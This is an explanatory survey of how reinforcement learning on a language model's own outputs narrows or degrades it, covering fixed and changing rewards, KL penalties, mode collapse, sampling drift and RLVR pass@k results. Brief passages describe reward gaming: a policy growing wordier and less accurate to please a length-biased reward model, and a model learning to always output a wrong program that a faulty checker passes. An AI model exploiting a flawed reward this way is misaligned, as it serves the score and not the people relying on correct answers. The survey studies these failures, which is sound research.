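# Fixed and changing objectives: when training a model on its own outputs degenerates

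## Fixed rewards, changing rewards and closed loops: the basic terms

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers first train it to imitate human-written text. Many then train it further on its own text. The model writes several answers to a question, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its actions instead of examples of correct ones. The method can make a model much more accurate, but it can also narrow the model to a handful of outputs that score well despite being repetitive, poor or wrong. Researchers disagree about what causes this narrowing.

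### The training loop

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the many published versions of this training to one loop. The developer samples prompts from a collection, and the model generates responses. An external source (paid raters or a checking program) labels the responses good or bad, and the developer adjusts the model using those labels. The loop then repeats, with the adjusted model generating the responses for the next round of training.

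The model in this role is a policy, written π(y|x): the probability of output y for input x. The reward r(x, y) is the number that one output receives. The adjustment step turns the rewards into weights and moves the model's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + η · (1/M) Σ Zᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x),

where M is the number of sampled responses, Zᵢ the weight on response yᵢ, and η a small step size. A positive weight makes a response more probable and a negative weight makes it less so. One limit follows at once, and Davis and Recht point it out: if the model never produces a correct answer and nobody supplies one, the loop has no correct answer to reinforce.

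An objective is the quantity that training maximises, and it depends on the whole distribution over outputs. The most common objective is the expected reward, J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), the average reward over the policy's own outputs. A reward is fixed, or stationary, if it assigns the same output the same number in every round.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those preferences. They then train the policy against the reward model's scores. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics as typical checks.

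GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a rule for computing the weights, and it works with either kind of reward. As described in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), it samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of eight is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets a weight of about 2.65. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about 0.38, though its reward is still 1. If all eight earn the same reward, the weights are zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the group gives no learning signal.

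### Entropy and the KL penalty

The entropy of a policy π, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out its distribution over outputs y is. A policy that always gives the same output has entropy zero. A policy that names each face of a six-sided die equally often has entropy log 6 (about 1.79 with natural logarithms), the maximum for six outcomes.

Most training of this kind also includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model π₀, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and β sets its strength. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into familiar parts:

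−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π₀(y).

The penalty rewards both entropy and outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability. If the reference model is uniform, the second reward is the same for every output, so the penalty acts only as an entropy bonus.

### Reward and objective

GRPO's weights change during training, but its goal does not. Davis and Recht show that, with right-or-wrong rewards, training with these weights increases a fixed function of p, the policy's probability of a correct answer. For GRPO the function is close to the arcsine of the square root of p. For REINFORCE, a much older and simpler method, it is p itself. Both functions increase with p, so both are highest when the policy puts all its probability on correct answers. Neither depends on how the policy divides that probability among several correct answers.

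Entropy is a clearer example, because the reward has to change. Suppose a model has two possible outputs, A and B, and the objective is entropy alone. Raising entropy means giving each output y a reward of −log π(y), up to a constant that is the same for both. If the model produces A nine times in ten, the reward is 0.11 for A and 2.30 for B. At an even split, both rewards are 0.69. The reward for A therefore rises more than sixfold while the objective stays the same.

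No fixed reward could have had the same effect. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the objective under a fixed reward as linear in how often the policy takes each action. Some policy that always makes the same choice is therefore among the best, but such a policy has the lowest possible entropy. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that a whole class of objectives cannot be expressed as fixed rewards in this sense. Their remedy is a game in which a second player resets the reward each round to the slope of the objective at the average of all policies so far, and the learner maximises that reward. The guarantee applies to the average of the learner's policies, not to the last one. In the two-output example, a learner that switches entirely to the rarer output each round will alternate between A and B forever. Its average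 tends to an even split, but a developer who keeps only the final policy gets a model that always gives the same output.

### Three things that "non-stationary" can mean

A changing reward is non-stationary, but the term covers much more. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) calls the label too broad to support useful comparisons by itself. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) sorts cases by what changes and what drives the change. Three cases matter for training on a model's own outputs.

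In one kind of change, somebody alters the reward from outside, for example when a developer swaps in a new reward model halfway through training. Khetarpal and colleagues call such change passive because the learner's actions don't cause it.

The reward can also depend on the current policy. The formula stays fixed, but the reward it gives a particular output changes as the policy changes. A rarity reward, for example, is larger for outputs the policy seldom produces. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a simple version that divides an outcome's reward by its current probability. A correct answer worth 1 then earns 2 when the policy gives it half the time and 100 when the policy gives it once in a hundred times. The majority-vote reward of *TTRL* (2025) also depends on the policy. An answer earns 1 if it matches the model's most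 frequent answer and 0 otherwise, so this reward, unlike a rarity reward, favours answers that are already common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the most common answer's share of the vote can grow round by round even when that answer is wrong.

A reward's dependence on the policy therefore doesn't determine whether outputs become more varied or more alike, and training under such a reward can still converge. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies learners whose policy alters both the reward and the environment. It proves that repeatedly optimising a suitably regularised objective converges to a stable policy, under assumptions about how the environment responds. A closely related type, the novelty reward, favours outputs or behaviours that differ from a stored record of past ones, so it depends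 on the policy's history as well as its present state.

In the remaining case, the scoring rule stays the same while the inputs or opponents change. A chess player who moves up a league faces stronger opponents under the same rules. In training, the developer may feed in harder problems or use self-play, in which copies or earlier versions of the system act as its opponent or set its tasks. In rock-paper-scissors, rock earns +1 against an opponent who always plays scissors, but −1 once that opponent switches to paper. Khetarpal and colleagues point out more generally that a player's expected reward for a move is an average over what the other players do, so it changes as they learn, even though the rules don't. Self-play also partly resembles the shortcut, because the learner's own progress changes the opponent.

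### Closed loops and outside signals

A loop is closed when both the data and the reward come from the system itself. An outside signal is information that the system does not determine, such as real data, the rules of a game, or a program that checks answers. By this definition, RLVR is not a closed loop, even though the model writes all of its own training text.

Papers differ on whether a proof checker is part of a closed system or external to it. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) places the checker inside the system, because nothing enters after the start. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) counts the same checker as external, because the model's current outputs do not determine its verdicts. The papers agree that the checker helps. The second usage is more useful for tracing where a correction comes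 from.

Li and colleagues also give the standard argument for why closed loops should fail. Let X be the truth about the task, Z the model before a round of training, and Z′ the model after it. If Z′ depends on X only through text that Z generated, the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, gives I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An outside signal S raises the ceiling:

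I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z).

The last term is the information S provides about the task beyond what the model already contains. They add that the signal must also stay fixed, because a judge that changes with the model closes the loop again.

The inequality is sound, but it proves less than its users sometimes want. It allows a closed loop to stay the same, and Li and colleagues need to add finite samples and imperfect optimisation to derive a decline. It also limits information rather than performance. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, observe that under finite resources different procedures can make different parts of the same information usable. For example, a model that answers correctly 60 per cent of the time could learn to do so every time without learning anything new about the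 world. The paper also distinguishes closure from autonomy, since a system that reads instruments and runs experiments with nobody present is still open to correction.

### When narrowing is a fault

Training is partly meant to narrow a model's outputs. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types by the kind of variety a user would want. The answer to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should not vary. A request for the number of divisors of 196 also has one answer, though users may welcome different ways of working it out. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers. A model asked to simulate rolls of a die should not always answer four, even though four is a valid roll.

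Degeneration means that the reward rises or holds steady while a needed quality that it does not measure, such as correctness or variety, falls. If the reward falls too, training has simply failed. Lower entropy is not degeneration when a question has one right answer and the model gives it, because the question does not need varied answers.

The die example shows how a model can degenerate when the task needs variety but the reward scores outputs one at a time. The result is usually called mode collapse, in which probability concentrates on one or a few outputs although others are as good. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, suggests that it persists because each default output looks better, while the lost diversity shows only across many outputs. A model can also degenerate because the reward measures the wrong thing. If a reward model favours long answers,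 for example, the policy can become wordier and less accurate as its score rises.

A common way to detect lost variety on checkable tasks is to measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For independent samples with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 30 per cent of the time before training, then always solve the first and never the second afterwards. Its average single-try accuracy rises from 30 to 50 per cent, but its average pass@10 falls from 97 to 50 per cent.

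Model collapse has a similar name but is a different process, and it can occur without a reward. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as models progressively forgetting the true data distribution as they train on earlier models' output.

### The claim and its parts

The disputed claim is that training on a fixed reward in a closed loop degenerates. People often add a second claim, that changing the reward solves the problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) firmly states that pure closed loops degrade, and adds that nobody has established how little outside grounding would be enough. Bailey (2025) focuses on the reward in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, arguing that fixed reward functions can limit an agent's ability to adapt and proposing an algorithm that updates the reward from within.

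Familiar examples usually fit only part of the claim. RLVR has a fixed reward but an open loop, while majority voting has a closed loop but a changing reward. The closest match to the whole claim is a model trained against a frozen copy of itself as judge, where the reward never changes and the judge starts with no information that the policy lacks. Four conditions are mixed together here, and each can vary independently.

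1. The shape of the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* puts the blame here: the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and a KL penalty merely opposes it.
2. The source of the data. The model may train only on its own text or on a mixture with real data, and the share of real data does not decide the matter alone. In the simplest mixture model of Zenil and colleagues, which ignores sampling error, real-data shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards nothing and still remove the whole of the initial error in the end. Shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on leave about 29 per cent of it for good.
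3. The source of the reward. It may come from a checking program, a frozen reward model, or the policy's own votes. Schaul's worry about the frozen reward model is that it makes the system self-contained but exploitable.
4. The amount of optimisation. Theorems about the best policy describe where training would end if it ran to completion. Actual runs stop early, or carry a KL penalty strong enough to hold the policy near its starting point, and a flawed reward can do little damage over a short distance.

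## Why a fixed reward concentrates a model's outputs

For a single prompt, expected reward is J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y), where π(y) is the model's probability of producing output y and r(y) is that output's fixed reward. The formula has no term for variety. Moving one percentage point of probability from an output that scores 0.9 to one that scores 1.0 raises J by 0.001, whether the better output already has 1 per cent of the probability or 98 per cent. Because the gain never shrinks, the policy that maximises J gives the lower-scoring output zero probability.

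The possible distributions over three outputs form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same output. When the reward is fixed, expected reward is a linear function on this triangle, so it reaches its highest value at a corner. If two outputs tie for the best score, every point on the edge between their corners is equally good, but a policy that mixes outputs with different scores is never optimal.

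Ties for the highest reward are normal in RLVR, because a checking program gives every correct answer a 1. A reward model produces finely graded scores, so it rarely gives two different outputs exactly the same one. It might score two equally good poems 0.71 and 0.73, and the policy with the highest expected reward would then never write the one scored 0.71.

The best-scoring output may also be wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a checker that passes some wrong answers and fails some correct ones. The outcome in their model depends on J, the pass rate of correct answers minus the pass rate of wrong ones. (J here is a property of the checker, not the objective.) If J is positive, the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero, and the checker's errors only slow the process. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B,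 to write Python code under artificial checker errors, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. But because J averages over all wrong answers, it can be positive even when one wrong answer passes more often than correct ones. If correct programs pass 95 per cent of the time and one particular wrong program always passes, the model gets the highest expected reward by always producing that wrong program.

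### The optimum under a KL penalty

With the KL penalty, the objective becomes

J_β(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

To find its maximum, write each reward as β log exp(r(y)/β) and merge the two sums:

J_β(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The expression under π(y) would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

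The objective is then β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy. Different ways of dividing probability between tied outputs no longer all score the same, because the penalty makes the objective strongly concave, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* points out.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this old formula to ask whether π\*, the policy that training aims at, is itself varied. Following the gradient of J_β is the same as reducing the divergence from π\*, so even perfect training with unlimited computing power can't produce more variety than π\* has.

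Every output that the reference model can produce keeps some probability in π\*, however small β is. Strictly speaking, the penalised optimum is never a single output unless the reference model was already limited to one. The probabilities can become too small to matter, however. Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds:

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

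Suppose the reference model produces two outputs equally often and one of them scores 0.1 more than the other. The table gives the odds in favour of the better-scoring output at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues also analyse a variant that penalises KL(π₀‖π) instead of KL(π‖π₀), and the last column gives the odds for that variant.

| β | Odds, usual penalty | Share left for the lower-scoring output | Odds, reversed penalty |
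| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 | 0.005% | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | e¹⁰⁰, about 2.7 × 10⁴³, to 1 | effectively none | 200 to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used weight for the KL penalty. At that weight, a difference in score between two good outputs that may be only noise in the reward model is enough to remove one of them entirely. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus doesn't help, because an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model.

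The reversed penalty concentrates outputs much less in this example. Its optimum is β π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the odds grow roughly in proportion to 1/β instead of exponentially. At odds of 200 to 1, a user would still rarely see the second output. GX-Chen and colleagues note that common implementations of GRPO may in effect estimate the reversed penalty.

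A higher probability under the reference model can offset a lower reward. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, an output with reward 0.75 is 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as another with reward 1.0. The formula gives the two equal probability when β is about 0.13. In their simulation, the lower-reward output was more likely at the optimum when β was 0.15, and the higher-reward output was more likely when β was 0.10. Lowering β therefore changes which output is more likely, and the two are close to equally likely only in a narrow range of β.

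### Equal rewards keep the reference odds

When two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so their odds at the optimum equal their odds in the reference model for every value of β. If the reference model gives one correct answer fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the same holds for the reversed penalty.

They count this as a second cause of collapse. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), concludes that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. The table above supports this for unequal rewards and small β. For equal rewards, "collapse" is misleading, because the optimum keeps all the variety that the reference model had among its correct answers.

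Suppose the reference model gives correct answer A 30 per cent of the time, correct answer B 2 per cent, and wrong answers the remaining 68 per cent. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β at 0.1 or below, the optimum is very close to 94 per cent A and 6 per cent B. A is still fifteen times as common as B, but B is about three times as common as before, and the chance that ten samples include it rises from 18 to 48 per cent. So if B disappears during training, this optimum is not the reason. For developers who want A and B equally often, GX-Chen and colleagues propose an adjusted reward.

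They also ran a test in which one of two equally rewarded answers did, in effect, disappear. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all runs but one ended up producing a single number. In most of them the number was 1, which the untrained model already favoured. The formula predicts that the original odds between 1 and 2 should survive at every β. Unless those odds were already extreme, the runs favoured one number more strongly than the optimum does. The formula also can't explain why different runs settled on different numbers, so the explanation has to lie in the path that training takes.

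### What happens along the way

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses that path in a stripped-down model. Each possible outcome i has its own adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zₖ). Training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in infinitely small steps, with no sampling. Raising zᵢ raises pᵢ and lowers every other probability in proportion, and working through the derivative gives

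dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ aᵢ,

where aᵢ, the advantage, is the reward of outcome i minus the policy's current average reward. The log-odds between two outcomes then change at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ.

The factor pᵢ appears because the model learns from an outcome only when it produces it. An outcome that appears ten times as often receives ten times as many updates. The paper concludes that a small lead makes itself larger, so probability ratios grow exponentially and collapse is inevitable, even between outcomes with equal rewards and regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties.

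The equation is right, but several of the conclusions don't follow from it. A KL penalty changes the objective and adds terms to its gradient, so training in this model moves towards π\*, where every output of the reference model keeps some probability. The theorem applies only if the objective remains expected return, which isn't the case with a penalised objective.

The growth isn't exponential either. With only two outcomes whose rewards differ by Δ, let x be the odds in favour of the better one. The paper's equation reduces to

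dx/dt = 2Δ x²/(1 + x)²,

which is always less than 2Δ. The odds therefore grow no faster than a straight line. The paper's argument treats the favourite's update as something that keeps growing. In fact the favourite's advantage shrinks as it takes over, because the average reward catches up with its own reward.

The abstract of the same paper describes a different equation, in which the log-odds change in proportion to the difference in reward. That equation belongs to the natural policy gradient, a method that measures the size of a step by how much the output distribution changes instead of by how much the logits change. This cancels the factor pᵢ, and the rate becomes

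d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = rᵢ − rⱼ.

Under the natural gradient, the odds of a better-rewarded outcome over a worse one grow exponentially. For a reward difference of 0.1, going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes about 46 units of time, compared with about 546 under the plain softmax gradient. But the natural gradient leaves the odds between equally rewarded outcomes unchanged. Neither equation produces both exponential growth and collapse between such outcomes.

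### Equal rewards in the softmax model

If every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and training doesn't change the model. This is a counterexample to the claim that collapse is inevitable. The claim is more interesting when some outcomes earn no reward.

Take two correct answers, A and B, that each earn 1, and a wrong answer that earns 0 and has probability w. The average reward is 1 − w, so both correct answers have an advantage of w, and the log-odds between them change at the rate

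d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = w (p_A − p_B).

The likelier correct answer does gain on the other, as the paper says. The rate contains w, however, and training is removing the wrong answer at the same time:

dw/dt = −w² [(1 − w)² + p_A² + p_B²].

Once A dominates, the bracket is close to 2, so the error w falls like 1/(2t) and the odds of A over B grow slowly, like the square root of the training time t. The odds grow without limit, so in this model B's probability approaches zero unless A and B start with exactly equal probabilities.

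Suppose training starts with two correct answers, A at 30 per cent and B at 20, and a wrong answer at 50, so A is 1.5 times as likely as B. By the time the model is 99 per cent accurate, A is 4.8 times as likely as B, which still has 17 per cent of the probability. At 99.9 per cent accuracy A is about 13 times as likely, and at 99.99 per cent about 38 times. Each tenfold cut in errors takes roughly ten times as long as the one before. A developer who stops at 99 per cent would notice that the model favours A but would still get B about one time in six.

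In their softmax analysis of GRPO, Rad and colleagues also find that the correct answer with the highest starting probability eventually ends up with all the probability. The probability of a wrong answer again falls as a power of time, like 1/t² with a perfect checker and like 1/t if the checker sometimes rejects correct answers. GRPO converges faster than the plain gradient because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which becomes small when nearly all answers are correct. In the three-answer example, this changes only the speed. GRPO divides every advantage by the same number, so the policy passes through the same distributions as it does under the plain gradient, and A still leads by 4.8 to 1 at 99 per cent accuracy.

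Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same algorithm, finding that GRPO leaves the odds between correct answers constant. The results differ because of the assumed geometry. They model training with the natural gradient, which they call replicator flow, a term from evolutionary theory. Their framework gives a third result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. Under DPO, the odds between equally good outputs move towards one to one. They state that their theorem covers only the algorithms they analyse, not every objective built on a single score.

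None of these equations describes a language model literally, because a model has no separate logit for each complete answer. All its answers share the same parameters, so an update that favours one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers. How closely real training resembles the plain softmax gradient or the natural gradient is an empirical question.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* reports a small experiment on equal rewards. On a grid, 35 paths lead to end point A and 7 to end point B, and both end points earn the same reward. If all 42 paths were equally likely, 83 per cent of them would end at A. After GRPO training with an entropy bonus, nearly 100 per cent did, although the policy had found both end points early on. The softmax equation predicts a shift in this direction, but chance alone would also tend to produce one.

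### Losing variety by chance

The equations above use average updates, but a real training step uses a limited number of samples. Suppose a model gives each of two correct answers half the time, and the developer draws eight samples. The chance that each answer appears exactly four times is only 27 per cent. Otherwise, one answer appears more often, and an update that reinforces every correct sample makes that answer slightly more probable. The next eight samples are drawn from the new probabilities. If the two answers earn the same reward, expected reward does not push the model back towards an even split.

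Biologists call the equivalent process in populations genetic drift. In Fisher and Wright's standard model, each generation is a random sample, with replacement, of the one before. *Structural Drift* (2010) describes drift as a random walk, like the bankroll of a gambler who plays until he is broke. The model has no selection, and because it also has no mutation, a variant whose share reaches zero can't return. *Fitness Uniform Optimization* notes the same problem in evolutionary algorithms, where a finite population without enough mutation will converge on a single genome even with no selection pressure. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) connects this to language models retrained on their own text, but drift needs only repeated sampling and can occur within one training run.

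Drift is serious with large steps and small batches, but it can be negligible in a short run with small steps and large batches. Let p be the share of one of two equally rewarded answers, and measure variety by p(1 − p), which is largest at an even split and zero when the model gives only one of the answers. Suppose each step moves the policy a fraction η of the way towards the shares in a batch of B samples. The expected value of p(1 − p) then falls by a fraction η²/B per step. With complete replacement (η = 1) and eight samples, half the variety is gone after about five steps. Reducing η to 0.1 increases this to about 550 steps, and also increasing the batch to 64 samples makes it about 4,400.

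The expected share never changes during this process, so an answer that starts with 20 per cent of the probability wins in 20 per cent of runs and disappears in the rest. This distinguishes drift from the softmax effect, in which the initial leader always wins. In the grid experiment, where the leader starts with 83 per cent, pure drift would make B win in about one run in six. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to say 1 or 2, the results looked more like drift, since most runs settled on the number that was already more likely and some apparently did not. This is suggestive at best, because both effects can operate in the same run.

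Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove that sampling alone is enough to concentrate a model's outputs. They study models that must find a path between two points in a network, with a reward of 1 for a valid path, 0 otherwise and no KL penalty. Even after the model has stopped making errors, the expected divergence between its choices and an even spread over the valid next steps never falls from one update to the next. Each update raises the logit of the sampled choice and lowers the others, by amounts that cancel on average. But the divergence is a convex function of the logits, so random changes that average to zero still raise its expected value.

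In one experiment, a one-layer transformer learned to find paths between pairs of points in a random 100-point network. Without a penalty, it reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training pairs and stayed there while the number of distinct correct paths continued to fall, until it produced only one path for each pair. Its accuracy on new pairs fell as training continued, so the loss of variety hurt performance in a way that the training reward did not measure.

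The result depends on whether the reward keeps reinforcing correct answers when every sampled answer is correct. Wang and colleagues' reward does, reinforcing whatever correct path the model happens to sample. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every answer is correct, so that group causes no drift. Apart from side effects of training on other questions, chance can alter the balance between correct answers under GRPO only while some sampled answers still fail. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add sampling noise to their model of GRPO and find that the odds between correct answers stay constant on average but drift randomly until one answer or a small subset has nearly all the probability. The noise in their equation does not fade when all the answers are correct, so the equation probably overstates drift on questions that the model has already mastered.

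A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations, the log-odds between two equally rewarded answers return towards the reference value at a rate of β. At β = 0.1, half of a chance deviation disappears in about 7 units of time. At β = 0.001 it takes about 690, so new deviations have much longer to build up before the old one has gone. The penalty also can't restore an answer that the model has stopped producing if training uses only the model's own samples. Accordingly, in Wang and colleagues' analysis of training with the penalty, each choice at a resting point has either the probability that a formula like π\* assigns to it or probability zero. In their path-finding experiment, stronger penalties preserved more distinct paths but left the model less accurate on the pairs it had trained on.

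## What training on fixed rewards has done to language models

Researchers have found that training language models on fixed rewards does different damage depending on the kind of reward. A reward can be accurate but incomplete, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where it doesn't measure variety among correct answers. Other rewards, such as a reward model's scores, only approximate what the developer wants.

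### Better first attempts, fewer solvable problems

The dispute over what RLVR does to a model began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, kept falling.

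Later results are less uniform. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to write SQL, a database query language, and to solve maths problems. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) trained two small models on maths. The table shows each model's results before and after GRPO, in per cent.

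| Study | Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, SQL (Bird, the training domain) | 42.4 → 58.5 | pass@16: 75.0 → 67.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, SQL (Spider, other databases) | 71.0 → 73.0 | pass@16: 93.2 → 80.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | up 0.9 points | pass@8 to pass@64: 55.1 → 51.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | up about 20 points | pass@8 to pass@64: 65.4 → 67.7 |
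| Li, Galhotra and Cardie | Qwen2.5-0.5B, maths | 20.9 → 24.8 | pass@8: 44.2 → 45.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 36.7 → 37.9 | pass@8: 59.9 → 60.2 |

The worst trade-off was on Spider, where training gained 2 points on the first attempt but lost almost 13 over sixteen attempts. The two smallest models lost nothing at k = 8, but this is only weak evidence against Yue and colleagues' finding, because their base models usually needed far more attempts to overtake the trained ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on average but fell by nearly 7 points on each of two AIME competitions. An AIME year has only thirty problems, so each drop amounts to two problems.

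Pass@k on a single problem falls only if p, the chance that one attempt is correct, falls. The penalised optimum derived in the previous section multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every problem, so p doesn't fall on any of them. A drop in average pass@k therefore means that the model has become less likely to solve some problems, which the objective does not require. Yue and colleagues saw this in Qwen2.5-7B. After training, the number of problems the model solved nearly every time rose, but so did the number it never solved.

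A likely reason is that updates on easier problems can make the model worse at a hard one, and GRPO does nothing to offset this if every sampled answer to the hard problem is wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that trained Llama models could solve only about 85 per cent of the problems that the base model had solved. Training on SQL also lowered the average pass@k on a group of maths benchmarks from 60.4 to 52.4 per cent. These are losses of correctness, though papers usually describe them as lost diversity.

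The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. When Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001, first-attempt accuracy barely changed, but pass@128 was much lower than without it. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' SQL experiment, the usual penalty raised pass@16 on Bird from 67.7 to 71.8 per cent but lowered the maths average further, to 48.5. They did better with the reversed penalty, KL(π₀‖π), which kept the maths average at 61.0. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reversing the penalty, because their method applies the reversed penalty only to problems that the starting model solves reliably and computes it from that model's stored correct answers. Training on those answers may account for much of the benefit.

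Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, attribute the narrowing to two biases. Selection bias arises because correct answers the model is already likely to give are more likely to be sampled and rewarded. Correct answers that nobody samples earn nothing, so this bias can remove them. Their second bias, "reinforcement bias", is less convincing. They prove that, when the developer knows every correct answer, each one gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had. But proportional gains leave the odds between correct answers unchanged, and by the paper's own measure the model has lost no diversity.

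Experiments by Gai and colleagues help show when variety matters. A bonus for answers that were unlikely under the base model improved results on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, but worsened them on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A penalty on unlikely answers had the opposite effects. Gai and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of correct solutions per problem, which is high in Countdown and low in MATH-500.

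### The dispute over new solutions

Yue and colleagues also concluded, more strongly, that current RLVR adds no new reasoning abilities and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved almost every problem that its RLVR-trained version solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they tested this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every k.

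One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 problems that it got right in less than 5 per cent of attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, also from 2025, Wen, Liu and colleagues counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They reported that the trained model then stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts they tested.

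The best-known reply is *ProRL*, which researchers at NVIDIA published in May 2025. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed at every attempt. Pass@k improved most where the starting model was weak, but at large k it fell on some maths benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, much as Yue and colleagues had found. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for curriculum training.

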